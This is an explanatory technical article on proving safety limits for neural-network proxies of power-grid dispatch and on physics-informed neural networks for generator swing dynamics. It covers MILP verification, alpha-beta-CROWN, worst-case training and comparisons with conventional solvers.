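Every generator has a minimum and a maximum output. A line can carry only so much current before it overheats and sags. The voltage at each node has to stay within a band around its nominal value, often 5 or 10 percent either way. An optimisation program treats these limits as hard constraints and rejects any answer that breaks one. A neural network trained to copy the program's answers only approximates them. Because the cheapest dispatch usually runs some generators or lines right at their limits, a small error in the wrong direction breaks a limit.

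Suppose a network predicts a generator's output as $\max(0,\,2d-1)$, where the demand $d$ lies between 0 and 1, and the generator's limit is 0.9. The output breaks the limit only when $d$ exceeds 0.95. The violation averages 0.0025 over all demands but reaches 0.1 at $d = 1$. Testing the network on 20 random demands will miss the problem with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. Ninety tests would reduce this to 1 percent, but a real surrogate model has an input for every load. If a violation occurs only when ten independent loads are all in the top 5 percent of their ranges, a random test finds it about once in ten trillion tries.

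Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, measured this gap on standard test grids. Their networks had three layers of 50 ReLU units and predicted the solution of DC dispatch, a simplified problem that holds voltages constant and makes the flow equations linear. Each load could vary separately between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. On a grid with 118 nodes, or buses, the predicted outputs were off by only 0.31 percent of the generators' ranges on average, yet the largest violations looked like this:

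| 118-bus grid | Generator limits (MW) | Line limits (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over test cases | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| Worst among 100,000 sampled cases | 149.4 | 15.6 |
| Proved worst case | 997.8 | 510.8 |

The proved worst-case violation of generator limits is almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. In about half of the networks that Venzke and colleagues trained, the worst generator violation was at the slack generator, which covers the difference between demand and the output assigned to the other generators, so their errors can add up there. The worst cases lay at the edges of the permitted range of demand, and the researchers could reduce these violations by training on a wider range than the network would meet in use.

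### Each unit as a yes-or-no choice

The proved figures in the table come from rewriting the network as an optimisation problem. Each ReLU unit is either off or on. Let $z$ be its input, known to lie between $z_{\min} < 0$ and $z_{\max} > 0$, and let $b$ be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. The unit's output $y$ then has to satisfy

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le z_{\max}\,b, \qquad y \le z - z_{\min}(1-b)$$

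If $b = 0$, the unit is off, and the first and third inequalities force $y$ to be 0. If $b = 1$, the unit is on, and the second and fourth force $y$ to equal $z$. In the toy network, $z = 2d - 1$ runs from −1 to 1, so the output is 0 with the unit off and at most 1 with it on, reached at $d = 1$. An optimiser compares the two cases and returns the worst output of 1, a violation of 0.1, along with the demand that causes it. Everything else in a ReLU network is multiplication by fixed weights and addition, so the whole network becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can solve exactly given enough time.

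Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, were the first to apply this to power systems. Their networks classified the grid's operating points as safe or unsafe. For a given point, the program either proved that no small change in the inputs could change the classification or found one that did, known as an adversarial example. Adding such examples to the training data for a 9-bus grid improved the network's accuracy and robustness. The 2020 work on dispatch went further by computing how large a violation could be.

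Exact verification quickly requires more computation as networks grow. A network with 150 units has $2^{150}$ on-off patterns, roughly $10^{45}$, although a solver can discard most of them in groups. Venzke and colleagues fixed any unit that had stayed on, or stayed off, throughout their sampled data, which removed 56 percent of the on-off choices. This shortcut weakens the guarantee, because a unit that was off in 100,000 samples could still switch on at a demand between them, and the program would then exclude that demand from its search for the worst case. Even with this shortcut, when they tried to find how far a prediction could be from the true optimum, the solver had not finished after three hours on the 162-bus and 300-bus grids.

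### Branch-and-bound on graphics processors

Specialised verifiers start with a bound that is quick to compute and examine individual units only where that bound is too loose. Suppose the toy network has a second unit and its output is $\max(0,\,2d-1) - \max(0,\,4d-3)$, with a limit of 0.6. The true peak is 0.5, at $d = 0.75$, so the network stays within the limit, but the verifier has to prove it.

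The verifier first bounds each unit with a straight line. The first unit's output is at most $d$, and the second unit's is at least $\alpha(4d-3)$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The network's output is therefore at most $d - \alpha(4d-3)$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives an upper bound of 1, and the best choice, $\alpha = 1/4$, gives 0.75. Both are above 0.6, too loose to prove the limit, so the verifier branches on the first unit. If that unit is off, $d$ is at most 0.5, the second unit is off too, and the output is 0. If it is on, its output is exactly $2d - 1$, and setting $\alpha = 1/2$ gives an upper bound of 0.5. Both branches stay below 0.6, which proves the limit holds.

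The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after these slopes $\alpha$ and the multipliers $\beta$ that include each branch's condition in the bound. Its calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound many branches at once.

*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) adapts neural-network verification to dispatch proxies. A grid has hundreds of limits, and checking them one by one is slow. Since $\min(x, y) = x - \max(0,\,x-y)$, extra ReLU layers can compute the smallest margin among all the limits, so only that number needs to be verified. The paper tested a 1,000-unit network for a 300-bus grid, with every load allowed to vary by 25 percent either way. α,β-CROWN took 18 seconds to prove that none of the 68 generator limits would be exceeded, while Gurobi, a general-purpose solver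 running without a graphics processor, had not finished after an hour.

However, that test used generator limits raised by 20 percent. At the real limits, and with limits raised by 10 percent, both programs found violations, α,β-CROWN in about 6 seconds and Gurobi in under 40. The large speedup was therefore in proving a guarantee that does not hold at the real limits. Finding violations quickly is still useful, because an engineer can retrain the network and check it again within minutes.

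α,β-CROWN also won the 2026 edition of the field's yearly competition, against twelve other tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the scoring, which awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the organisers run the proposed counterexample through the network itself. They point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a case extremely close to a limit can still go either way.

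### Training against the worst case

Verification after training can show that a network is unsafe but doesn't repair it. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, included the worst-case violation in the training objective. At each training step, the program computes an upper bound on the worst violation over the entire range of demand and adjusts the weights to lower it. They used the fastest version of the bound, which has fixed slopes, during training, then ran the full branch-and-bound search afterwards to see what they could prove. They worked with the full AC equations, which include voltages and reactive power, on four grids with 57 to 793 buses, and let every load vary between 60 and 100 percent of its nominal value.

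Giraud and colleagues compared two designs. A "power" network predicts the generators' output and voltage settings, and a conventional solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state. A "voltage" network predicts the voltage at every bus, from which line currents and generator outputs follow by algebra, so a verifier can check all of them. Power is the product of voltage and current, and a verifier that uses linear bounds has to enclose each product between planes, which is tight only if the ranges of voltage and current are narrow. The team therefore penalised voltage and current violations from the 50th pass through the data and added generator violations after the 300th, once the ranges had shrunk.

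The table gives the voltage network's worst violations, without and with the new penalty. Power and voltage are in per unit, where 1 per unit of power is normally 100 MW on these test grids. The line figures are the excess in squared current.

| Grid | Generator power, worst of 5,000 tests | Generator power, proved ceiling | Voltage, proved ceiling | Line current, proved ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
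| 57-bus | 0.10 → 0.30 | 68.9 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0 |
| 118-bus | 1.21 → 1.48 | 71.0 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
| 300-bus | 3.80 → 3.70 | 171.9 → 17.2 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793-bus | 0.75 → 0.76 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.3 → 2.12 |

The proved ceilings from before the new training are too high to be real violations. A generator that exceeded its limit by 3,820 per unit would produce about 382,000 MW, on a grid whose total load is 13,218 MW. Giraud and colleagues explain that the search ran out of time, after 100 or 300 seconds depending on the grid, and that the bounds for ordinary networks are very loose. The true worst case lies between the worst sampled violation and the proved ceiling, which for the 793-bus grid means between 0.75 and 3,820 per unit before the new training and between 0.76 and 4.66 after it. The sampled violations grew on the smallest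 grid and hardly changed on the others. The new training has certainly made the networks much easier to verify, but it is less clear how much safer it has made them.

The paper describes all operational constraints as verified, meaning that each kind of violation has a proved ceiling. For the voltage network, that ceiling is zero only for line currents on the 57-bus grid. A voltage 0.35 per unit outside its band would be a disaster on a real grid, and Giraud and colleagues accept that this figure may have to come down before widespread use. They argue that the generator violations matter less, because operators can clamp a generator's setting to its limit. But another generator then has to supply the difference, which changes the line flows.

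The voltages that the voltage network predicts also imply slightly different loads from the real ones. On the 793-bus grid they matched the active power of individual loads to only about 85 percent on average, down from about 90 percent without the penalty. With the real loads the grid would settle at other voltages, which the proof doesn't cover. The power network avoids this problem because its solver restores the balance exactly. But verifiers can't yet trace bounds through an iterative solver, so nobody has proved anything about that network's line flows. On the 300-bus grid, the new training almost halved the proved ceiling for generator power, but the network's worst sampled line violation rose from 1.20 to 1.77.

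The voltage network ran 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the conventional optimiser, and the power network 40 to 140 times faster. The power network is slower but keeps the physics intact, and running 40 times faster may be enough for many purposes.

### An attacker who chooses the loads

A violated limit is a poor measure of harm for some neural networks, because operators will react to the violation. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how many customers could lose power if a neural network decided which lines to switch off when the lines might start wildfires. Operators have less than a day to make this decision, and the exact optimisation takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid.

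Chevalier and colleagues set this up as a game. An attacker chooses the loads, within 25 percent of normal, along with the fire risk of each line and the weight the operator puts on fire risk. The neural network switches lines in response, and a defender then readjusts the generators to keep as many customers supplied as possible. The researchers replaced the defender's problem with an easier convex one and merged the two players' problems into a single maximisation. A solver could handle this in about half a minute, even for a neural network with nearly 10 million parameters.

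On grids of 14, 24 and 118 buses, the attack always found more lost load than the worst of 100 random samples, from 1.1 times as much on the 14-bus grid to 3.6 times as much on the 24-bus grid. It raised most active loads but, surprisingly, lowered most reactive ones, probably because lines carrying less reactive power look safe to switch off.

An attack like this can reveal that a network is dangerous, but failing to find a dangerous case doesn't prove that it is safe. The solver stops at a local optimum and the easier problem tends to understate the damage, so a worse case may exist. A perfect optimiser might also shed a lot of load if the fire risk were high enough. Because the experiment doesn't compare the network's decision with the best one for the same inputs, it doesn't separate the network's errors from the effect of the fire risk.

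### Stability conditions that pass a large sample

Sampling is still the usual test for networks that judge stability, where the equations are harder to bound. Han, Xu and Zhang (*Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis*, 2026) trained neural networks to give each bus of a small grid a local pass or fail, based on its own equipment and its lines. If every bus passes, the grid should return to balance after a small disturbance. During training they searched for grids that passed at every bus but were unstable according to the full equations, and retrained on any they found. They accepted the condition once a sample of 40,000 passing cases contained no unstable ones.

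If the cases are random, a clean sample of that size justifies 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 13,000 passing cases is unstable. This guarantee is weaker when the test is repeated, because the procedure keeps retraining and testing until some version passes, and a condition that was wrong once in 10,000 cases would pass each test about 2 percent of the time. The estimate also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the sample. When Han and colleagues applied the condition trained on a 4-bus grid to a 123-bus grid, only 7 percent of the cases it passed were stable. The condition trained on the 123-bus grid made no errors on the smaller grids, and it still held in 40 of 42 trials that removed one bus from the 123-bus grid. They also found that it rejects fewer stable grids than an analytical rule does.

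Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, learned an energy function for large disturbances and checked it with a formal solver on small grids, starting from six buses. For grids of about 50 buses or more they relied on samples, because the computation needed for a proof rises steeply with size. They argue that a guarantee for the larger grids is "almost assured", since grids of every size share the same few neural networks. Sharing networks makes transfer between sizes more plausible, but the 4-bus condition failed on larger grids, which suggests that the mix of training grids matters a great deal.

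### False measurements

Proofs that a network respects the grid's limits assume that its inputs are accurate. A dispatch proxy proved safe for every demand between 60 and 100 percent will return safe settings for the demand it receives. If a sensor or an intruder reports 70 percent when the real figure is 90, those settings may violate the grid's limits.

Aygul, Mohammadpourfard and Genc (2026), in *Vulnerability of data-driven transient stability prediction to cyber-physical attacks*, fed falsely scaled-up measurements to 18 machine learning models that predict whether generators will stay in step after a fault. Models that did very well on clean data could perform substantially worse, especially on a 179-bus model of the western North American grid, and misclassified unstable cases as stable. Tests on the smaller 39-bus grid underestimated this vulnerability.

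A model called ROCKET resisted the attack well. It passes the measurements through many filters and uses the proportion of each filter's outputs that are positive. Multiplying every measurement by the same positive number changes that proportion very little, which is probably why the attack failed. Shifting the measurements in time or altering only some of them might work better.

### Outages, time and the grid model

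Most proofs for dispatch proxies cover a single steady state of an intact grid. If a line trips, the equations change and the proof no longer applies. In 2023 Chevalier and colleagues also tried to verify a proxy against the loss of any one line, using a four-bus grid and a neural network with four units. Their quick bound proved safety only when they widened the line limits considerably. It was inconclusive with limits between 0.75 and 1.5 times normal, although the exact solver showed that the neural network was safe in every case.

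Dispatch must also account for the time a generator needs to move from one setting to the next. A proxy can choose a safe setting for noon and another for 12:05 that no real plant could reach in five minutes. Giraud and colleagues leave these ramping limits for future work. Verifiers can in principle go beyond steady states, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to use the same software to check other properties, including whether a Lyapunov function decreases throughout a region. For networks that predict how a grid changes over time, a proof has to bound the error of the whole predicted trajectory, which is a separate problem.

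A complete proof holds only for the grid model it uses. Venzke and colleagues proved in 2020 that no permitted demand would make their proxy overload a line on the 57-bus grid, but they used the DC power-flow equations, which ignore reactive power. Real lines also carry reactive current, which heats them just as active current does, so a line just under its limit in the DC model could exceed it in reality.

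## How does a physics-informed neural network encode the grid's equations?

In a physics-informed neural network (PINN), the grid's equations are part of the training, whereas verification examines a network after training. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Power Systems* (Misyris, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) brought the method to power systems with the swing equation of one generator on a very large grid. Earlier surrogates learned only from simulated examples and needed a great many. The 2019 network used 40 known values of the rotor angle, plus 8,000 points where the program checked only whether the predicted curve satisfied the swing equation.

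A physics-informed neural network takes as inputs a time and whatever differs from case to case, such as the rotor's starting angle and speed or the turbine's power, and outputs the rotor angle at that time. It can compute the angle at ten seconds directly, whereas a simulator works through the trajectory step by step from the start. Misyris and colleagues kept the starting state the same in every case, so their network's two inputs were a time of up to 20 seconds and a mechanical power between 0.08 and 0.18 per unit. The network had only five layers of ten units and trained in under four minutes on a laptop.

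### Slopes, residuals and a worked example

To check a predicted curve against the swing equation, the program needs the curve's slope and acceleration. A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions, each with a known derivative, so the program can differentiate the whole sequence with the chain rule, a method called automatic differentiation. For a single unit with the output $a\tanh(wt+b)$, this gives the slope $aw\,(1-\tanh^2(wt+b))$, which is exact apart from rounding. Differentiating again gives the acceleration.

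With the angle in radians and time in seconds, the swing equation for the single generator is

$$m\,\frac{d^2\delta}{dt^2} + d\,\frac{d\delta}{dt} + B\sin\delta = P$$

where $m$ is $2H$ divided by the normal speed in radians per second, $d$ is the damping coefficient, $B$ is the most power the connection can carry and $P$ is the turbine's power. The residual is what remains when the predicted angle $\hat\delta$ goes into this equation:

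$$R(t) = m\,\frac{d^2\hat\delta}{dt^2} + d\,\frac{d\hat\delta}{dt} + B\sin\hat\delta - P$$

For small swings around the balance point, a straight line can replace the sine, and the restoring term becomes a stiffness times the deviation. Take a machine with unit inertia, a stiffness of 4 and no damping, and suppose that the network predicts a deviation of $0.1\cos(2t)$. The slope is $-0.2\sin(2t)$ and the acceleration is $-0.4\cos(2t)$, so

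$$R(t) = -0.4\cos(2t) + 4 \times 0.1\cos(2t) = 0$$

and the curve satisfies the equation exactly. If the machine has a damping coefficient of 0.4, the same curve leaves a residual:

$$R(t) = 0.4 \times \big(-0.2\sin(2t)\big) = -0.08\sin(2t)$$

If the equation left out this damping, the residual would be zero and give no sign that the real machine has it.

The program computes the residual at points called collocation points, and their placement matters. The residual $-0.08\sin(2t)$ is zero at the start and every 1.57 seconds after that, so a program that checked only at those instants would find no error. Scattering thousands of points at random makes this very unlikely. Adding points is also easy, because computing a residual requires no simulated or measured answer.

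### The training loss

The residual alone can't pick out the right curve. In the undamped example, a flat line at zero also has no residual, and neither does any other swing of the form $a\cos(2t) + b\sin(2t)$. The starting angle and speed determine which of these the rotor follows, so the training loss has to include them. Kang, Kim and Yun (2026), in *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models*, use a loss with three terms. For a network that outputs the angle, it becomes

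$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{j=1}^{N_c} R(t_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda_i\Big[\big(\hat\delta(0)-\delta_0\big)^2 + \big(\hat\omega(0)-\omega_0\big)^2\Big] \;+\; \lambda_d\,\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{q=1}^{N_d}\big(\hat\delta(t_q)-\delta_q\big)^2$$

where $\hat\omega$ is the slope of $\hat\delta$. The first term averages the squared residual over $N_c$ collocation points. The term in brackets compares the start of the curve with the true starting angle $\delta_0$ and speed $\omega_0$, and the last one compares the curve with $N_d$ simulated or measured angles. The weights $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_d$ set how much a mismatch in the start or the data counts against a mismatch in the equation. Training adjusts the network until this total stops falling.

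Yin and colleagues isolate the effect of the residual term in a teaching example. They trained two identical networks from the same initial weights on a few samples of a generator's swing, but for one of them they also applied the residual term at 300 collocation points. That network followed the true angle and speed more closely between the samples, where the other had no training data.

The form of the equation also affects training. Misyris and colleagues tried a network with separate outputs for angle and speed, which needs one residual to match the speed to the slope of the angle and another for the power balance. Training it took 50,000 collocation points and about 30 minutes, and its angle error was still about seven times that of the network that predicted only the angle.

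A full grid model also has algebraic equations. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Dynamic Resilience Assessment of Power Systems With Data Center Load Events*, trained a network on a 33-node feeder with a large data centre, without using simulated trajectories. The network takes the feeder's present state and predicts the state 0.01 seconds later, so the change over one step can be used to approximate the time derivative. One part of the loss penalises steps that violate the differential equations, and the other penalises voltages at which reactive power doesn't balance at the load nodes. Simulating eight seconds takes 800 steps, with each output used as the next input.

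### Soft and hard constraints

Every term in such a loss is a soft constraint, a penalty that training can trade against the others. Training may leave a small imbalance of power at one node if this improves the fit to the data elsewhere. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) shows this trade-off in a model of a distillation process, where it was difficult to find a penalty weight between 0.1 and 100 that gave both a good fit and good compliance with the constraints. The penalty is also averaged over many points, so the average loss can be low even when the constraints are violated locally. *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (2026) lists this among the standard failures of the method.

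A hard constraint is a formula that can't break the rule, whatever the weights. The starting state is the easiest case. If $N(t)$ is the network's raw output, the program can define the predicted angle as

$$\hat\delta(t) = \delta_0 + \omega_0 t + t^2 N(t)$$

At $t = 0$ the last term and its slope are both zero, so the angle and speed are right even before training. With $t$ in place of $t^2$, the angle would still be right, but the starting speed would depend on $N(0)$. When a network outputs every state separately, the factor only needs to be zero at $t = 0$. *Controlling synchronization dynamics via physics-informed neural networks* (Luo, 2026) multiplies the output by $1-e^{-t}$ and adds the starting state, but keeps the equations of the coupled oscillators as a penalty.

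Kirchhoff's current law is an algebraic rule that everything flowing into a node must flow out again. Researchers enforce it either through the loss or by correcting the network's predictions. *Scale-Adaptive Power Flow Analysis with Local Topology Slicing and Multi-Task Graph Learning* (2026) adds the imbalance at each node to the loss. *KCLNet* (2025) corrects the predicted flows by projection, which replaces them with the nearest set that balances. Suppose that three lines meet at a node without a load, and the network predicts inflows of 0.50, 0.30 and −0.74 per unit, which add up to 0.06 instead of zero. Subtracting 0.02 from each gives 0.48, 0.28 and −0.76, which balance. On a real grid, each line touches two nodes, so the program has to solve for all the corrections together. A network can also include a layer that solves the power-flow equations. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal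 Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) reviews this approach, which resembles the solver behind the "power" network for dispatch.

The swing equation is usually imposed as a soft constraint, meaning a penalty during training, because it has to hold at every instant and no simple correction to a finished curve can enforce that. *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion* (2025), a review from another field that uses the same method, recommends hard constraints by default and penalties where hard constraints are too difficult to build or slow the training too much. It lists differential equations among the difficult cases for networks that output a continuous curve.

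A penalty on a conserved quantity reduces violations but doesn't rule them out. *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Baez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a PINN on five textbook physics equations. For a wave equation, the total that should have stayed constant was off by 2.1 in the ordinary PINN, by 0.4 with an extra penalty on that total, and by 0.00001 with a projection. But conserving the total doesn't guarantee an accurate solution. On a two-dimensional transport problem, the projected version conserved the total almost perfectly, but its solution had an error of 8 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for the ordinary PINN.

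Other hard constraints can be too rigid for a grid. In *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture*, Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025) point out that networks built to conserve energy cannot represent friction. Such a network would also misrepresent a generator, because damping removes energy from every swing. They prefer to keep the known equations inside a numerical solver, let a network learn only the missing part, and enforce the algebraic rules with a projection at each step. They warn that a projection used only during training gives no guarantee after training.

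### Identification and control on a single generator

Kang and colleagues compared soft and hard uses of the swing equation with a purely data-driven model, all on the single-machine system. The soft model was a PINN. The hard model kept the swing equation inside a numerical solver and adjusted only the inertia and damping until the solver's output matched the data. The data-driven model was a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network learns how fast the system changes from any given state and a solver computes the trajectory.

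To identify an unknown inertia or damping coefficient with a PINN, the program treats it as one more adjustable number in the loss. Grid operators could use such estimates because the inertia of a grid changes with the mix of plants running. Kang and colleagues added random noise to an oscillating trajectory and measured the error in each estimate:

| Noise in the data | Inertia, PINN | Inertia, solver | Damping, PINN | Damping, solver |
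|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 0.002% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 1 percent | 0.24% | 0.07% | 1.3% | 4.9% |
| 5 percent | 0.33% | 0.16% | 2.4% | 23% |

Kang and colleagues found that the solver estimated inertia more accurately than the PINN at every noise level and converged much faster. But its damping estimate was poor when the data were noisy, and the PINN's was about ten times better. They conjecture that damping affects the trajectory only weakly, and that the PINN's many weights may absorb some of the noise that would otherwise distort the estimate.

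They computed one linear quadratic regulator from the solver-based model and another from the data-driven model. This conventional controller feeds back the angle and speed, with gains that balance deviations against control effort. The solver's estimates from the noisiest data gave a controlled trajectory within 0.3 percent of the ideal one for the angle and 2.8 percent for the speed, despite the 23 percent error in damping. The data-driven model, tested on a generator with different constants, had errors of 3 to 4 percent in the matrices that describe the system near its balance point. The resulting gains were 9.611 and 3.585, against the correct 9.608 and 3.622, an overall difference of 0.36 percent.

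These results are weaker evidence about the learned models than they seem. The gain on the speed acts as added damping. In the solver's test, Kang and colleagues' weights make this gain about 3.4, more than 300 times the machine's own damping of 0.01, so an error in the machine's damping has little effect. In the data-driven test, the gain on the angle is $\sqrt{k^2+100}-k$, where $k = 0.4$ is the machine's stiffness, and a 3 percent error in $k$ changes the gain by only about 0.1 percent. A controller with lower gains would depend more on the model and would be a stricter test of it.

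Kang and colleagues left the PINN out of the control test because it had learned one trajectory as a function of time, and a controller changes the trajectory. To predict the response to a new control input, the network would have to take that input as well as time, which makes training harder, or be retrained each time. For the same reason, it did badly when they trained the models on the first 10 seconds and tested them over 20. Its average error in the angle of the oscillating generator was 27 percent, against 4 percent for the data-driven model. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the PINN, since collocation points need no data and could have covered the later seconds too.

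### Why training fails

The terms of the loss can differ greatly in size. For example, suppose a generator naturally swings once a second and its swing equation is divided by $m$, so that the acceleration has no coefficient. A small ripple at three cycles a second in the predicted angle then adds about 100,000 times as much to the squared residual as to the squared error in the angle. An error at the generator's own frequency adds almost nothing to the residual, because a free swing is itself a solution. Training can therefore mainly remove ripples and neglect the starting condition, the only term that determines which swing is correct. Dividing the equation by $m$ also changes the balance between the terms.

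Adjusting the weights helps up to a point. Chao and colleagues scaled each residual by the typical size of its variable, then gave the differential equations a weight of 100 and the algebraic ones a weight of 1. *PINNeval* (2026) recommends a separate weight for every equation and describes methods that adapt the weights during training, for instance by equalising the gradients, which determine how training changes the network. In *Stabilized Adaptive Loss and Residual-Based Collocation for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), adaptive weights cut the boundary errors on two standard test problems about tenfold. On one of them, Burgers' equation, the overall error still stayed near 49 percent, so imbalance was not the only problem.

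Algebraic equations can also have more than one solution. Suppose a source at a voltage of 1 per unit feeds a load of 0.5 per unit through a reactance of 0.5, and the load draws no reactive power. The equations hold at a load voltage of 0.97 and also at 0.26, where a much larger current carries the same power. Real loads run at the higher voltage. Chao and colleagues saw a PINN converge to an incorrect low-voltage solution when they based its loss on a Runge-Kutta method. This method divides each time step into several stages, which gives the network more quantities to predict. With short steps, the gradients from the differential equations also became very small. Their one-stage loss avoided the problem on the feeder they tested.

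Stiff and oscillating equations are difficult even with a sensible loss. *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) tested two proposed fixes on standard equations from physics, with several random starts for each setting. One is to compute with about 16 significant digits instead of 7, so that rounding doesn't make the optimiser stop too early. The other is to use a different type of network, which predicts overlapping stretches of time, and add a penalty when the predictions for those stretches disagree. A run counted as a success if its error was below 5 percent. On a transport equation with steep, fast-moving waves, an ordinary network succeeded in none of five runs, and in one of five with the extra digits. The new network with the agreement penalty succeeded in two of five, and in three of five with the extra digits. The extra digits turned two of its failed runs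 into successes but also made one successful run fail, so a single successful training run is weak evidence for a method.

The 2019 grid example is easier in this respect than it looks. Its inertia coefficient of 0.4 corresponds to an inertia constant $H$ of about 63 seconds on a 50 Hz grid, far above the usual 2 to 10, and its connection is very weak. The rotor therefore swings only about once every ten seconds, so the network had to reproduce roughly two swings in 20 seconds, while a typical generator would make 20 to 30. Even so, Misyris and colleagues found that accuracy was lower outside their power range of 0.08 to 0.18 per unit. The generator became unstable above this range and oscillated more below it. They suggested training a separate network for each regime.

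### Functions on the connections

An ordinary neural network multiplies by a number on each connection and applies the same fixed curve at every unit. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network instead has an adjustable function on each connection, and its units only add. *Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Power System Dynamics* (Shuai and Li, 2024) introduced these networks to the field, using splines, which are curves pieced together from short polynomials. On the 2019 example, the network had 195 adjustable numbers, compared with 481 for the ordinary PINN, and its median error was about a third as large. However, it took about ten minutes to train, compared with about half a minute for the PINN. It also tended to lose accuracy on the stable cases when trained further on unstable ones.

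Nosrati, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Modal–Augmented Chebyshev Physics–Informed Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Power Systems*, replaced the splines with Chebyshev polynomials. These begin with $1$ and $z$, and each later one follows from the two before it by $T_{k+1} = 2zT_k - T_{k-1}$, so the next are $2z^2-1$ and $4z^3-3z$. They are quick to compute, and those of higher degree oscillate more between −1 and 1, which should suit a swinging rotor. Nosrati and colleagues also built the starting state into the output as a hard constraint:

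$$\hat\delta(t) = \delta_{\text{lin}}(t) + \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^2 N(t)$$

Here $\delta_{\text{lin}}$ is the exact formula for a small damped swing with the right starting angle and speed, and $T$ is the length of the simulation. The network only has to learn how the real swing differs from that formula. The table shows results on the 2019 example, averaged over five random starts.

| Model | Angle error | Frequency error | Training time |
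|---|---|---|---|
| Small-swing formula, no network | 6.39% | 15.26% | none |
| Ordinary PINN | 1.59% | 5.26% | 82 s |
| Splines | 0.86% | 3.74% | 4,368 s |
| Chebyshev polynomials | 3.14% | 13.58% | 634 s |
| Ordinary network plus formula | 0.97% | 2.77% | 89 s |
| Chebyshev polynomials plus formula | 0.29% | 0.99% | 656 s |

Without the hard constraint, the Chebyshev network was less accurate than the ordinary network, although it reached the lowest training loss of all. The loss, taken from the 2019 paper, fixes the starting angle through the data but has no term for the starting speed. The Chebyshev network therefore satisfied the swing equation with curves whose starting speed was off by as much as 0.098 radians per second, when the correct value was 0.1. The hard constraint prevented this and cut the error by a factor of about ten. It also helped the ordinary network, so part of the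 improvement comes from the physics in the formula rather than the new type of network.

The combined method takes eight times as long to train as the ordinary PINN. The PINN's error only fell to 1 percent, however, even with ten times as many collocation points and more training time than the combined method used. Errors rose for both methods when Nosrati and colleagues reduced the damping, which leaves larger swings late in the simulation. The formula also requires a stable balance point after the disturbance. If a line trips and the remaining connection can't carry the turbine's power, no such point exists and the method can't be used, even though a generator about to fall out of step is one of the cases engineers most need to simulate.

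## How closely do physics-informed networks match trusted simulators?

Researchers verify a trained PINN by simulating the same event with an established solver and comparing the two trajectories. This measures the solution error, which is the distance between the network's trajectory and the true solution of the same equations. The errors are usually small on small test grids. Reported speed-ups range from none to ten-thousandfold, partly because researchers time different things.

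### One network for the whole grid

The first PINNs for power systems each learned a complete system. Misyris and colleagues computed the angle and frequency of a single generator up to 87 times faster than conventional methods. In *Learning without Data*, Stiasny, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) reported a speed-up of up to 100 times on the same kind of system, using a network trained on the equations alone.

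Stiasny, Misyris and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Transient Stability Analysis with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tested a network on Kundur's two-area system, a textbook grid with 11 buses and four generators. The grid loses up to 6 per unit of load, settles, and then suffers a short circuit, which ends after 50 milliseconds when a line trips. The network predicts the next two seconds. It was about 50 times faster than RK45, a general-purpose solver in the SciPy library, for predictions a few milliseconds ahead and up to 1,000 times faster for two seconds ahead. The gap widens because only the solver needs more computation to predict further ahead. The errors spread more widely in the cases an operator most needs to get right, those with load losses above 3 per unit, where the grid becomes unstable.

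In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Time-Domain Simulations*, Stiasny and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) extended the horizon to 20 seconds and added the 39-bus New England system. They simulated a sudden loss of up to 1,000 MW of load at one bus. Their networks were 10 to 1,000 times faster than the solvers in Assimulo, a package for differential-algebraic equations. With plenty of training data, the largest angle error in the test ranged from roughly 0.01 to 1 degree, depending on the network's size and random starting weights. The error was smaller on the 39-bus grid than on the 11-bus one because the larger grid happened to respond more smoothly. The networks took almost the same time on both grids, whereas the solver was slower on the larger one.

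Once trained, a PINN and an ordinary network of the same size do the same arithmetic, so the physics in the training did not cause this speed. The physics improved accuracy when simulated data were scarce. With 66 data points the PINN was clearly more accurate, but with 5,151 points an ordinary network did about as well. Simulating those 5,151 points took 3.9 seconds, while adding the physics residual lengthened each pass through the training data from 0.40 to 0.66 seconds. On a grid this small, running a few more simulations took less time than adding the physics. The reverse may be true when the data come from a slow electromagnetic transient program.

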